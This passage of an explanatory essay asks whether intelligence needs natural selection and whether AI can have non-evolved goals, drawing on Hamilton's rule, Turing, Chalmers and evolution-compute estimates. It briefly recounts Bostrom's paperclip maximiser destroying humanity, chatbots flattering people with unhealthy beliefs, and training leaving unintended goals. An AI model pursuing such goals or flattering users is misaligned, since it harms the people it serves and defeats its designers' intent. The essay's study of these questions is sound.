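# Intelligence without Darwinian evolution, and whether artificial minds can have goals other than evolved ones

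## What is a final goal, and which goals does evolution give?

Until the twentieth century, every known intelligent thing was an animal, and every animal is a product of natural selection, the process in which heritable differences that raise survival and reproduction become more common over generations. On the standard biological account, natural selection also gave animals motives such as hunger, fear, ambition and care for their children, because these helped some ancestors leave more descendants than others. Computer programs can now do much of what once required a brain, but engineers wrote them or, in recent decades, trained them on data. This raises the questions of whether a mind needs an evolutionary past and whether a mind without one could want things that no animal wants.

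Three claims run through the debate, and people often slide from one to the next:

1. Intelligence can arise without natural selection.
2. An artificial mind can have goals unlike those of evolved creatures.
3. Such a mind would be harmless.

The slide appears in an argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, summarise it roughly like this: because AI systems will not be products of natural selection, there is no reason to expect them to have a human-like drive for dominance, so humans need not feel threatened by intelligences of their own making. The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reasons in much the same way, though he sees other dangers, such as chatbots that flatter people who hold unhealthy beliefs and make those beliefs worse.

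Each step can fail. A machine that never evolved might still have evolved goals if its makers copied a human brain closely enough. Goals that no animal has ever had can still be harmful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, which Heylighen retells in order to reject it, is a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. No animal has that aim, but the machine kills everyone because it takes everything apart for material, including people. Evolution gave humans kindness as well as ambition, so a mind with no evolved drives would lack both, unless it got kindness from somewhere else.

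### Intelligence, goals and reward

A definition of intelligence that mentioned survival or reproduction would partly settle the argument in advance. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this definition with several alternatives. Legg and Hutter's definition is useful here because it doesn't specify the goal. They point out that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

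Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle be as clever or as stupid as you like and still have "more or less any final goal". This does not follow from defining intelligence without specifying a goal.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so helps it reach another goal. If someone takes a dull job to pay for a sailing trip, the job is an instrumental goal and the sailing is presumably a final one. The difference does not always show in behaviour. Two people may guard their health with equal care, one because she loves being alive and the other because he has a book to finish. An observer may not be able to tell their motives apart until the book is done.

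You can give a person a goal by explaining it, but explanation doesn't get far with a dog, so trainers use treats. Legg and Hutter build their formal measure on the same idea. Along with its ordinary observations, their agent receives a *reward*, a number that indicates how good its current situation is, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. In their smallest example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a reward for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess "one", since one head comes up half the time. If they are heavily biased, "none" or "two" may earn more reward, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch. The player's goal in a narrow sense is always reward, but in a broader sense it can be anything, because whoever designs the game decides what earns the reward.

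Legg and Hutter define their agent as one that pursues reward. In practice, reward is the score that reinforcement learning, a method of machine learning, uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Experiments are needed to find out whether a system trained this way ends up pursuing the reward, something that merely coincided with it, or nothing one could call a goal.

*Training*, the wider term, means automatically adjusting a network's numerical parameters so that the network scores better on a chosen measure. For a *language model*, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the measure is at first how well it predicts text. As Heylighen describes it, the model predicts the next words in an enormous body of human writing, and the adjustment strengthens the connections that produced a good prediction and weakens the others. Over many repetitions, billions of parameters come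 to encode the regularities of language and much of the knowledge in that writing. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it acts as an assistant.

### What natural selection needs, and what it favours

Training works towards a score that somebody picked, whereas natural selection happens without anyone choosing a target. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. Third, fitness, meaning how much a variant contributes to later generations compared with its rivals, is heritable, which means that parents that contribute more than average tend to have offspring that do too. While all three conditions hold, the population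 evolves.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the conditions can hold where culture rather than genes makes offspring resemble their parents. He also did not require any resource to be scarce. His example is two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they can use but divide at different speeds. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After five hours the first has doubled fifteen times and the second ten, so the first outnumbers the second 32 to 1.

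He also described experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied in a test tube. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders the copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. RNA molecules have no goals, so selection can work without them. Goals appear later, in creatures that can act, because a motive is then another heritable difference that affects reproduction.

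Some motives clearly help animals reproduce. An animal that does not look for water when dehydrated, or does not run from a predator, tends to leave fewer offspring than its neighbours, so any genes that contribute to this behaviour become rarer. Competing helps when resources are scarce and what one animal eats another cannot. Heylighen traces pecking orders among social animals and the human struggle for wealth, power and status to this kind of rivalry. But the example of the bacteria in broth suggests that such rivalry is a response to scarcity, which is very common in nature but is not part of selection itself.

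Care for others is harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator and so draw its attention to themselves. A monkey that kept quiet would run less risk and still benefit from the calls of others, so one would expect the quiet monkeys to have more offspring and the calling to die out.

The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, supplied the mathematics of an answer, which starts from the fact that relatives share genes. A gene that disposes its bearer to help a relative can spread when

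rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings r is 0.5. Let the help cost one offspring and bring the sibling three. Then rB = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, and selection favours the helping.

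Counting copies of the gene shows why, at least while the gene is rare. Each of the helper's own offspring would have had a one-half chance of carrying it, so giving up one loses half a copy on average. Each of the sibling's offspring has a one-quarter chance, so three extra ones add three-quarters of a copy. The gene therefore gains a quarter of a copy on average, even though the helper has fewer offspring. The same act would fail the test for a half-sibling (r = 0.25), since 3 × 0.25 is less than 1, and a first cousin (r = 0.125) would have to gain more than eight offspring to make up for the loss of one. The same reasoning applies to parental care. Hamilton saw little special about parents and offspring in this respect beyond their close relatedness, and full siblings are just as closely related.

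Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson claimed in 2010 that it "almost never holds", and more than a hundred colleagues defended the rule. In *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*, the philosopher Birch first distinguishes a special version of the rule from a general one, since the criticism may apply to only one of them. The outcome matters little for the question of which motives evolution gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that helper birds are much more likely to help relatives raise their young than to help unrelated pairs, and that Japanese macaques tend to defend close kin. Selection can evidently produce creatures that look after others, within limits that usually involve kinship.

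### Fitness is not what organisms want

Hamilton's inequality does not require an animal to know its relatives or multiply by r. Biological altruism concerns only the effects of behaviour on reproduction, so sterile worker ants qualify, though they presumably intend nothing. Hamilton was careful to say only that he expected species to evolve so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by r.

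The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, thought that many biologists had forgotten that organisms only appear to maximise their fitness. These biologists reasoned that because evolution tends to raise fitness, organisms must be trying to maximise it, and that a researcher can explain an animal's behaviour by showing how it helps the animal to reproduce now. Austin Hughes, one of the biologists they quote, held that if widespread current behaviour has a biological explanation at all, the explanation must be the behaviour's present contribution to inclusive fitness.

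Tooby and Cosmides answer that this gets the causation wrong. Selection kept the mechanisms that worked for an animal's ancestors in the conditions they met, so the animal's present conditions cannot have shaped it. If its behaviour still serves reproduction, that is because the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. "Evolution's goal" is a figure of speech for the direction in which selection pushes, and it is a mistake to treat it as a goal the organism has. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" because they run the mechanisms they inherited, whatever those now lead to.

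The taste for sugar is the usual example. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, human taste buds are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operate in a world of cheap chocolate. The liking for sugar has persisted even though its usefulness has changed. Contraception is a clearer example. Sexual desire raised ancestral fitness because sex led to children. People who use contraceptives satisfy the desire without having children, and few of them feel they have missed the point, which would be strange if they wanted sex in order to have descendants.

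Explaining how a system works doesn't rule out explaining its behaviour by a goal. A chess program only ever executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it maximises the value of its position. Animals don't maximise expected fitness in the same sense, because they respond differently when circumstances change. A chess program that meets a position nobody has seen before still picks the move it scores highest, because the scoring is part of the program. Humans who have cheap sugar or the pill follow their taste for sweetness and their sexual desire, even when this doesn't serve their fitness.

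Selection built tastes and desires rather than a wish for descendants, and part of the reason must be timing. An animal learns how many grandchildren it will have far too late to act on the information, and if it has to find out which berries are poisonous by eating them, it may not live to use the lesson. The psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of *vicarious selectors*, internal tests that stand in for selection by the environment, fits this problem well. In Heylighen's example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that would otherwise have killed it. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a site on cybernetics, Campbell's selectors form a nested hierarchy. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and foresight, which evolved later, lets it walk round the bush.

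A stand-in can be wrong. Heylighen notes that some sweet fruit is poisonous, but replies that selection weeds out organisms that systematically make such mistakes. It does so only over generations, and only if the mistakes reduce the number of offspring. Sugar became cheap much faster than selection works. Heylighen also writes that organisms have a value system aimed at maximising their fitness. This is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally it is the error that Tooby and Cosmides describe. Selection instead leaves organisms with *evolved drives*, motives such as hunger or fear that raised fitness in ancestral conditions.

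Many human final goals come from evolved drives, but for most people fitness is not one of those goals. A hungry person wants food for its own sake, even though eating looks to a biologist like a means to reproduction. Survival mattered to selection only so far as it led to reproduction, by the animal or its kin, yet most people want to go on living whether or not they will have more children. Writers on AI often treat this as a warning that training might also leave a system with goals other than the one its designers scored.

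### Three ways to differ from evolution

"Goals different from evolution's" can mean three things. It can mean goals other than fitness, which nearly everyone who has ever lived has had. It can mean goals other than evolved drives, as in a mind with no trace of hunger, fear, rivalry or affection. Or it can mean goals that a designer chose. In four cases, two real and two imagined, goals differ from evolution's in some of these senses but not others.

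| Goal | Other than fitness? | Other than evolved drives? | Chosen by a designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's liking for sweets | Yes | No | No |
| A sheepdog's urge to herd | Yes | Only in part | Yes, by breeders |
| A machine's aim of making paperclips, as instructed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An aim that a machine acquired in training by accident | Yes | Possibly | No |

The sheepdog is a product of domestication, in which humans control which animals breed. Boudry and Friederich use domestication as a model for AI development, because breeders can select for docility and obedience as readily as nature selects for aggression. Breeders chose the herding, but they produced it by reshaping an existing hunting drive. Contraception shows only that minds can act in ways that don't serve reproductive fitness. People who use it are still acting on ancient drives, so their example does not show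 that a mind could do without such drives, or that anyone could decide what to put in their place.

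## Can intelligence arise without natural selection?

The claim that a machine's intelligence arose without natural selection may mean one of three things. It may mean that the machine has no parents it resembles and no offspring that compete with others. It may mean that nobody made the machine by producing many variants and keeping the better ones. Or it may mean that the chain of causes that led to the machine includes nothing that evolved.

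A thing can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If engineers scanned a human brain and simulated it neuron by neuron, the simulation would belong to no reproducing population, but natural selection would have shaped nearly everything about how it worked. In a genetic algorithm, a computer generates variants of a program, scores them, and copies the best with small changes. The resulting program would owe its abilities to variation and selection, though it had never lived in nature. It is hard to think of anything intelligent with no evolved ancestry at all, except a mind that formed by chance.

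Today's language models meet the population condition fairly well. A company can make many copies of a model's parameters, but the copies are identical and don't reproduce. Companies do carry over what worked in one model to the next, which is a loose form of descent. Whether the models meet the method condition depends on whether training counts as a form of selection, which is disputed. They clearly fail the ancestry condition, because humans designed them, wrote most of the text they learned from and judged their answers.

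### Putting a designer in the place of nature

Turing (1950) suggested replacing natural selection with a person. He guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits could hold a conversation well enough to pass for a human. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

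Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure which variant is better and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter also needn't wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will help.

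Turing's child machine replaces natural selection with selection by an experimenter, who compares variants and keeps the better one. The proposal also rests on a guess. Turing hoped that a newborn's brain was something like a blank notebook, with so little mechanism in it that people could easily program an equivalent. If natural selection instead built a great deal into the newborn brain, the experimenter has to supply all of that too, and programming the child machine becomes most of the work. Turing did not claim to have proved anything, and he called some of his remarks "recitations tending to produce belief".

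Turing's account of the machine's education has aged well. He argued that rewards and punishments alone would teach too little, because the amount of information they give a pupil cannot exceed the number applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, being hit for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. The teacher therefore also needs another way to communicate, such as language. Developers of language models similarly use reward for only part of the training, after the model has learned from a vast amount of text. Turing also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the pupil.

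Sixty years later the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the general case as an argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then humans can produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

It follows that people will make such an intelligence unless something stops them from using their ability to do so, such as a war or a decision not to build it. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so designers who have both should be able to get the same result much faster.

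In *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?* (Nautilus, 2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum uses gazelles to illustrate the advantage of foresight. Lions eat generation after generation of gazelles until one is born with longer legs by chance. A robot gazelle that understood why longer legs help could redesign itself. On his account, random mutation is useful only because natural selection works without any prediction of which changes will succeed.

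Foresight helps designers less when they don't know what they are looking for. Blind processes also made the Sun, but that is no reason to think engineers will soon build another. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make a related point about the second premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Anyone who holds that engineers will manage what evolution managed needs evidence about engineers from outside the evolutionary argument. The usual comparison is with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, but not how long the engineering would take.

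Chalmers's first premise looks safer, since few biologists doubt that the human brain evolved. But he counts extraordinary luck among the things that would make the premise false. If intelligence appeared on Earth only through luck that occurs on one planet in a billion billion, the fact that it evolved is almost no evidence of whether designers could reproduce it.

### What the fact that humans evolved can show

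The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that evolution needed little luck to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. On the first, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. On the second, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. On both hypotheses, every evolved civilisation that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because otherwise nobody would be there to ask. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*. Since the observation is certain on either hypothesis, it gives no reason to favour one over the other.

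Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails is then a hundred times likelier than heads before you look at the room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

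Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were hard. Someone who accepted the assumption would keep this view even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Accepting the assumption also means being certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one initially gives that idea any positive probability. Some philosophers accept this reasoning, but people ought to be suspicious of an argument that uses no biological evidence to settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

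Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, fossils and other animals provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Human observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. The existence of echolocation on Earth is evidence that it evolves fairly easily, because observers could have existed without it.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems for their size, remember things and use tools. The crow and raven lineage split from the human one about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Learning, memory and tool use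 therefore evolved several times from a modest start, which counts against the idea that evolving them required astonishing luck.

This evidence doesn't settle how likely the earliest and latest steps towards human intelligence were. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so that step might have been extremely improbable. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, just as it had the light-sensitive proteins that many lineages later used in their eyes. No second species has reached the human level, perhaps because the step from crow to human is very hard, or because the first species to take it drives out rivals. Octopus brains might also work in a way that could never have led to anything like a human brain.

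The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably rare, based on how late it appeared on Earth. If intelligence usually arose in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect humans to have appeared early. They took about four billion years, and Earth will be habitable for only about another billion. Either the typical time is close to Earth's habitable lifespan, which would be a coincidence, or it is far longer and humans were lucky.

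The same dates limit how many lucky steps there can have been, though. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. In the simplest model, the chance of getting through n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. Take a habitable period of 5.5 billion years with 1.1 billion left. Among planets where all n steps succeed, the share that finish at least as early as the Earth did is then

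(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

For seven steps this is 21 per cent, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it would be about two in ten billion, so there were probably fewer than a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom add that, under the model, more than one hard step is very unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared a common ancestor.

Chalmers's first premise therefore remains reasonably plausible, as long as the improbable steps toward human intelligence came early. A designer of intelligent machines can run them on electricity without reinventing the living cell, so an improbable origin of life or of complex cells would matter little. A single very hard step between ape and human could still matter a great deal, and the model allows for one.

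### Repeating evolution in a computer

If natural selection produced intelligence once, one could in principle run something like it again as a program, and the cost would be one measure of what designers have to find a way around. Shulman and Bostrom estimated it from the number of neurons alive at any time. They allowed about 10^24 for insects and ten times as many, 10^25, for all animals together. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. To squeeze a billion years into one, a computer would need

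10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations per second

and would have to keep this up for the year. With cruder or more detailed models of a neuron, they gave a range from 10^31 to 10^44. (The crudest model they mention would seem to put the bottom of the range at 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and they concluded that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

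The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, she assumed that the average animal among our ancestors did as much computing as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time. That comes to a total of about 10^41 operations since the first neurons. She gave this method a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. Another of her estimates, based on one person's development from birth to age 32, was far lower.

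| What the figure covers | Operations in total | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Training on the scale of one human upbringing | 10^28 | Cotra |
| Animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | Cotra |
| The same, with simple model neurons | 3 × 10^44 | Shulman and Bostrom, converted from a rate to a total |

Grok 4 is a language model from xAI. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train it is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague, and later models may have used more, by an amount unknown outside the companies. Dividing Cotra's figure for evolution, 10^41 operations, by Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 gives 2 × 10^14, or about two hundred trillion training runs. Even if Grok 4's figure were a hundred times too low, matching evolution's computation would still take about two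 trillion runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the same efficiency, evolution's computation would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in ten minutes.

Developers evidently produced today's systems with far less computation than evolution required. The two figures cover different tasks, though, so they don't show that training is two hundred trillion times as efficient as evolution.

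Natural selection often works against greater intelligence, because bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Much of it also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. A breeder of programs who wanted only intelligence could skip most of this. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5 to 25 orders of magnitude. But estimates based on evolution count only what happens in nervous systems. A computer would also have to simulate some form of environment, which would add to the computation.

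The work behind a language model's training text is a much bigger omission. People with evolved brains worked out arithmetic, grammar, chemistry and computer programming, and the model learns from what they wrote down. The training figure includes none of that effort. A student who learns calculus in a year isn't a quicker mathematician than Newton, who had to work it out. The table's row for a single upbringing is perhaps the fairer comparison, since a child also starts with what others have already achieved. Grok 4's training was about a twentieth of that figure.

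### AlphaZero, and what trained systems do now

In 2017 the company DeepMind tested how much skill at board games depends on human records by training a program, AlphaZero, without them. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games and no advice on strategy. It began by playing random moves against itself. A network learned to predict which moves were promising and who would win, a search procedure used those predictions to look ahead, and training on the search results improved the network. Running on many specialised chips, AlphaZero was within hours beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

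A system can quickly discover for itself much of what human players took centuries to find out. Training AlphaZero took a lot of computation by the standards of the day. Epoch AI lists its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, as one of the first two models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

Board games suit this treatment unusually well, however, because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and the result is always clear. Very few everyday tasks are like that. AlphaZero also needed separate training for each of its three games, and none of that training would have helped it with everyday tasks. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense requires ability across a wide range of environments, and AlphaZero's range was tiny. Shulman and Bostrom had made the same point about the chess programs of their day, which beat humans at chess but used methods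 that nobody could easily adapt to other kinds of thinking.

The systems of 2026 can do a much wider range of tasks, and their developers trained them on human writing. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The newsletter Latent Space gives the score as 97.6 per cent, presumably the same result before rounding. OpenAI also says the model helped solve mathematical problems that had long been open. If so, it can do more than repeat what it has read, since nobody had yet written down the answers.

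However, when Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own ordinary work, none met the standard it sets for an employee. It reported this in November 2026, as summarised on its *Our latest work* page. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, and the two models that scored highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Whether this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on how much weight one gives to mathematics and how much to usefulness in office work. But defenders of Chalmers's second premise can now cite machines as well as birds. People have produced systems that solve a wide range of hard problems, and they did so without a reproducing population or rerunning evolution.

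### Every known designer evolved

One can accept all this and still think that natural selection plays a part in the origin of intelligence. Boudry and Friederich consider an alien species designed by another alien species. They argue that the chain of designers almost certainly began with creatures that nobody designed, because natural selection is the only natural process known to produce functional complexity. They cite the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued in 1983 that Darwin's theory should hold for life anywhere in the universe, a view he called "universal Darwinism".

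If Dawkins is right, the first intelligence to appear anywhere must have evolved. An intelligence with no evolved ancestor or designer would then be impossible, or at least extremely unlikely. His argument does not count against intelligent machines that belong to no population, or against making them by methods other than variation and selection. Turing and Chalmers both assumed that humans would design intelligent machines.

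AlphaZero's intelligence is harder to describe as an indirect product of natural selection than a beaver's dam is. Beavers inherit much of their disposition to build, and selection kept that disposition because dams helped beavers. The evolution of primates explains why there were people at DeepMind to write AlphaZero. But the reason AlphaZero plays one move rather than another lies in the games it played against itself, and those games had no effect on how many children its programmers' ancestors left.

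How much a machine inherits from human evolution depends on what its makers put into it. AlphaZero was given the rules of three games and a method of learning, while a language model is trained on a large part of everything people have written, including their writing about hunger, fear, jealousy and love.

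## Is training a neural network a form of Darwinian evolution?

When training begins, most of a neural network's parameters are random numbers. After a great many small adjustments, the network can play chess or write an essay, though nobody decided what the numbers should be. Training looks a lot like evolution, and some theorists think it is the same kind of process. If they are right, language models are products of selection, and one might expect training to have given them drives like those selection gave animals.

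### The case that all learning is selection

Donald Campbell made the broadest version of the claim in 1960, writing that a process of *blind variation and selective retention* is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Gary Cziko quotes the passage in *Universal Selection Theory* and applies the idea to antibodies, connections between neurons, scientific theories and computer programs. In each case, variants appear before there is any way to tell which will work, and the ones that pass a test are kept.

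A search can be blind without being random. Cziko describes a thief who has stolen a bank card and needs its four-digit code. If the thief tries all 10,000 codes in order, the search isn't random, but it is blind, because he has no reason to expect one code to work rather than another. Dean Keith Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he used to treat "blind" and "random" as equivalent, although Campbell never did. Simonton also points out that Campbell's article didn't cite Darwin.

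The argument for Campbell's claim is that new knowledge lies beyond what anyone already knows, so the only way to reach it is to guess and keep the guesses that turn out well. Cziko concedes that in this form the theory may be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. It becomes a claim that could be false when it denies any other way to learn. One rival is the old philosophical view that minds absorb associations directly from experience, without guessing first, and training a network to predict text looks rather like that.

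The psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar argument about behaviour. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981) he described selection as a kind of causation found only in living things, "or in machines made by living things". Natural selection was the first recognised example. When the article was reprinted, Skinner (1984) called operant conditioning "a second kind of selection by consequences". For example, if a rat presses a lever by chance and food arrives, the rat presses the lever more often.

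Reinforcement learning fits this description fairly well. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one and compares it with the others. Training then makes the better answers more likely, much as selection makes successful variants more common in a population. The variation among the answers isn't very blind, though, because the model's earlier training has already made sensible answers far more likely than nonsense.

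Calling training a form of selection is uninformative if "selection" can mean anything that improves. David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn tried to prevent this in *A general account of selection* (2001), which covers evolution, the immune system and learning by reward. Their definition requires copying, variation and interaction with an environment. Copying has to alternate with interaction, and the interaction has to determine which changes get passed on. We can use this definition to test whether gradient descent, the main method for training neural networks, is a form of selection.

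### Two update rules

Natural selection changes the share of a population that carries some variant. If the share is p, the variant's fitness is w and the average fitness in the population is w̄, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

Suppose 10 per cent of a population carries a variant with fitness 1.1 and the rest has fitness 1.0. The average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, so after one generation the variant's share rises to 0.1 × 1.1 / 1.01, or 10.9 per cent. If nothing else changes, about half the population will carry it after 23 generations.

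Gradient descent changes a single set of parameters, θ. It needs a *loss*, L, a number that shows how badly the network is doing, and the *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. A small number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step:

θ′ = θ − η∇L

For a network with one parameter, θ, and a loss of θ², the slope is 2θ, so at θ = 3 it is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, then to 1.92, and so on towards 0, where the loss is lowest. In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the parameters together, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

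Gradient descent keeps one setting of the parameters at a time and replaces it at each step, so there is no population to select from. Gabora (2013) made a similar objection to explaining Picasso's *Guernica* by selection. Picasso was not choosing among a generation of competing sketches, because making one sketch changed how he judged the next. Successive versions of a network don't compete either, although the loss function, unlike Picasso's taste, usually stays the same.

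Even if each version of the network counts as the parent of the next, every parent has exactly one offspring. With only one variant, its frequency p is 1 and its fitness w equals the mean fitness w̄, so the selection formula gives p′ = 1 at every step and no selection occurs. The new version also replaces the old one whether or not it performs better, so gradient descent fails the test that Hull, Langman and Glenn set.

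The variation isn't blind either, because the gradient fixes the direction of each change before anyone tries it. Simonton measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the idea is to come up at once, how useful it proves, and how much its creator knew beforehand about its usefulness. He meant the measure for human creativity, but it is easy to apply to training. A small enough gradient step scores close to 1, because it is certain to come up and predictably lowers the loss on the examples used to calculate it. A random mutation scores 0, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will help.

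Cziko sees selection nearly everywhere, but he classes backpropagation as instruction. He compares it to a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock and uses the marks left on the metal to file the key to fit, rather than trying ten ready-made keys until one turns, which would be selection.

Cziko has two replies on Campbell's behalf. The first is that gradient descent can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but still poor, and the remedy is to start again from different random numbers, which is blind variation. Developers do try out many designs and keep the ones that work, but this selection happens between training runs and can't account for most of what a network learns within one. The second reply is that any mechanism capable of instruction must itself have come from earlier selection. That concerns where the method came from, not how it works.

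### Estimating a slope from blind changes

Some training methods do use blind variation. An *evolution strategy* makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores the copies. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones. The scores provide an estimate of the gradient, so the method doesn't have to calculate it directly.

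Let the score be F(θ) = −θ², the loss above with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. At θ = 3, try changes of +0.1 and −0.1. The scores are F(3.1) = −9.61 and F(2.9) = −8.41. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the distance between the two points gives

(−9.61 + 8.41) / 0.2 = −6

This is the true slope. It is negative, so the score improves as θ falls, and the next step goes down from 3. With many parameters, the general formula averages over random directions v, each drawn from a standard normal distribution:

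estimated gradient = average of v × F(θ + σv) / σ

Here σ is the size of the noise. A direction that earns a high score pulls the parameters towards itself more strongly.

A noisy copy's score is a single number that combines the effects of all its parameter changes. If a copy with a thousand changed parameters does better than the original, its score doesn't show which changes helped. The effects of the irrelevant changes cancel out only when averaged over many copies. For a table of parameters with m rows and n columns, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance of a gradient estimate from one random direction as mn + 1, which can be read as a multiple of the squared length of the true gradient. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, that multiple is 1,000,001. Averaging over N directions divides the variance by N, so it takes about a million directions to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient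 itself. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

An evolution strategy has blind variation and something like a population, so it is closer to Darwinian evolution than gradient descent is. But its copies don't compete to survive, because the algorithm discards all of them, good and bad, after using their scores to update the original network.

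### What the mathematical links prove

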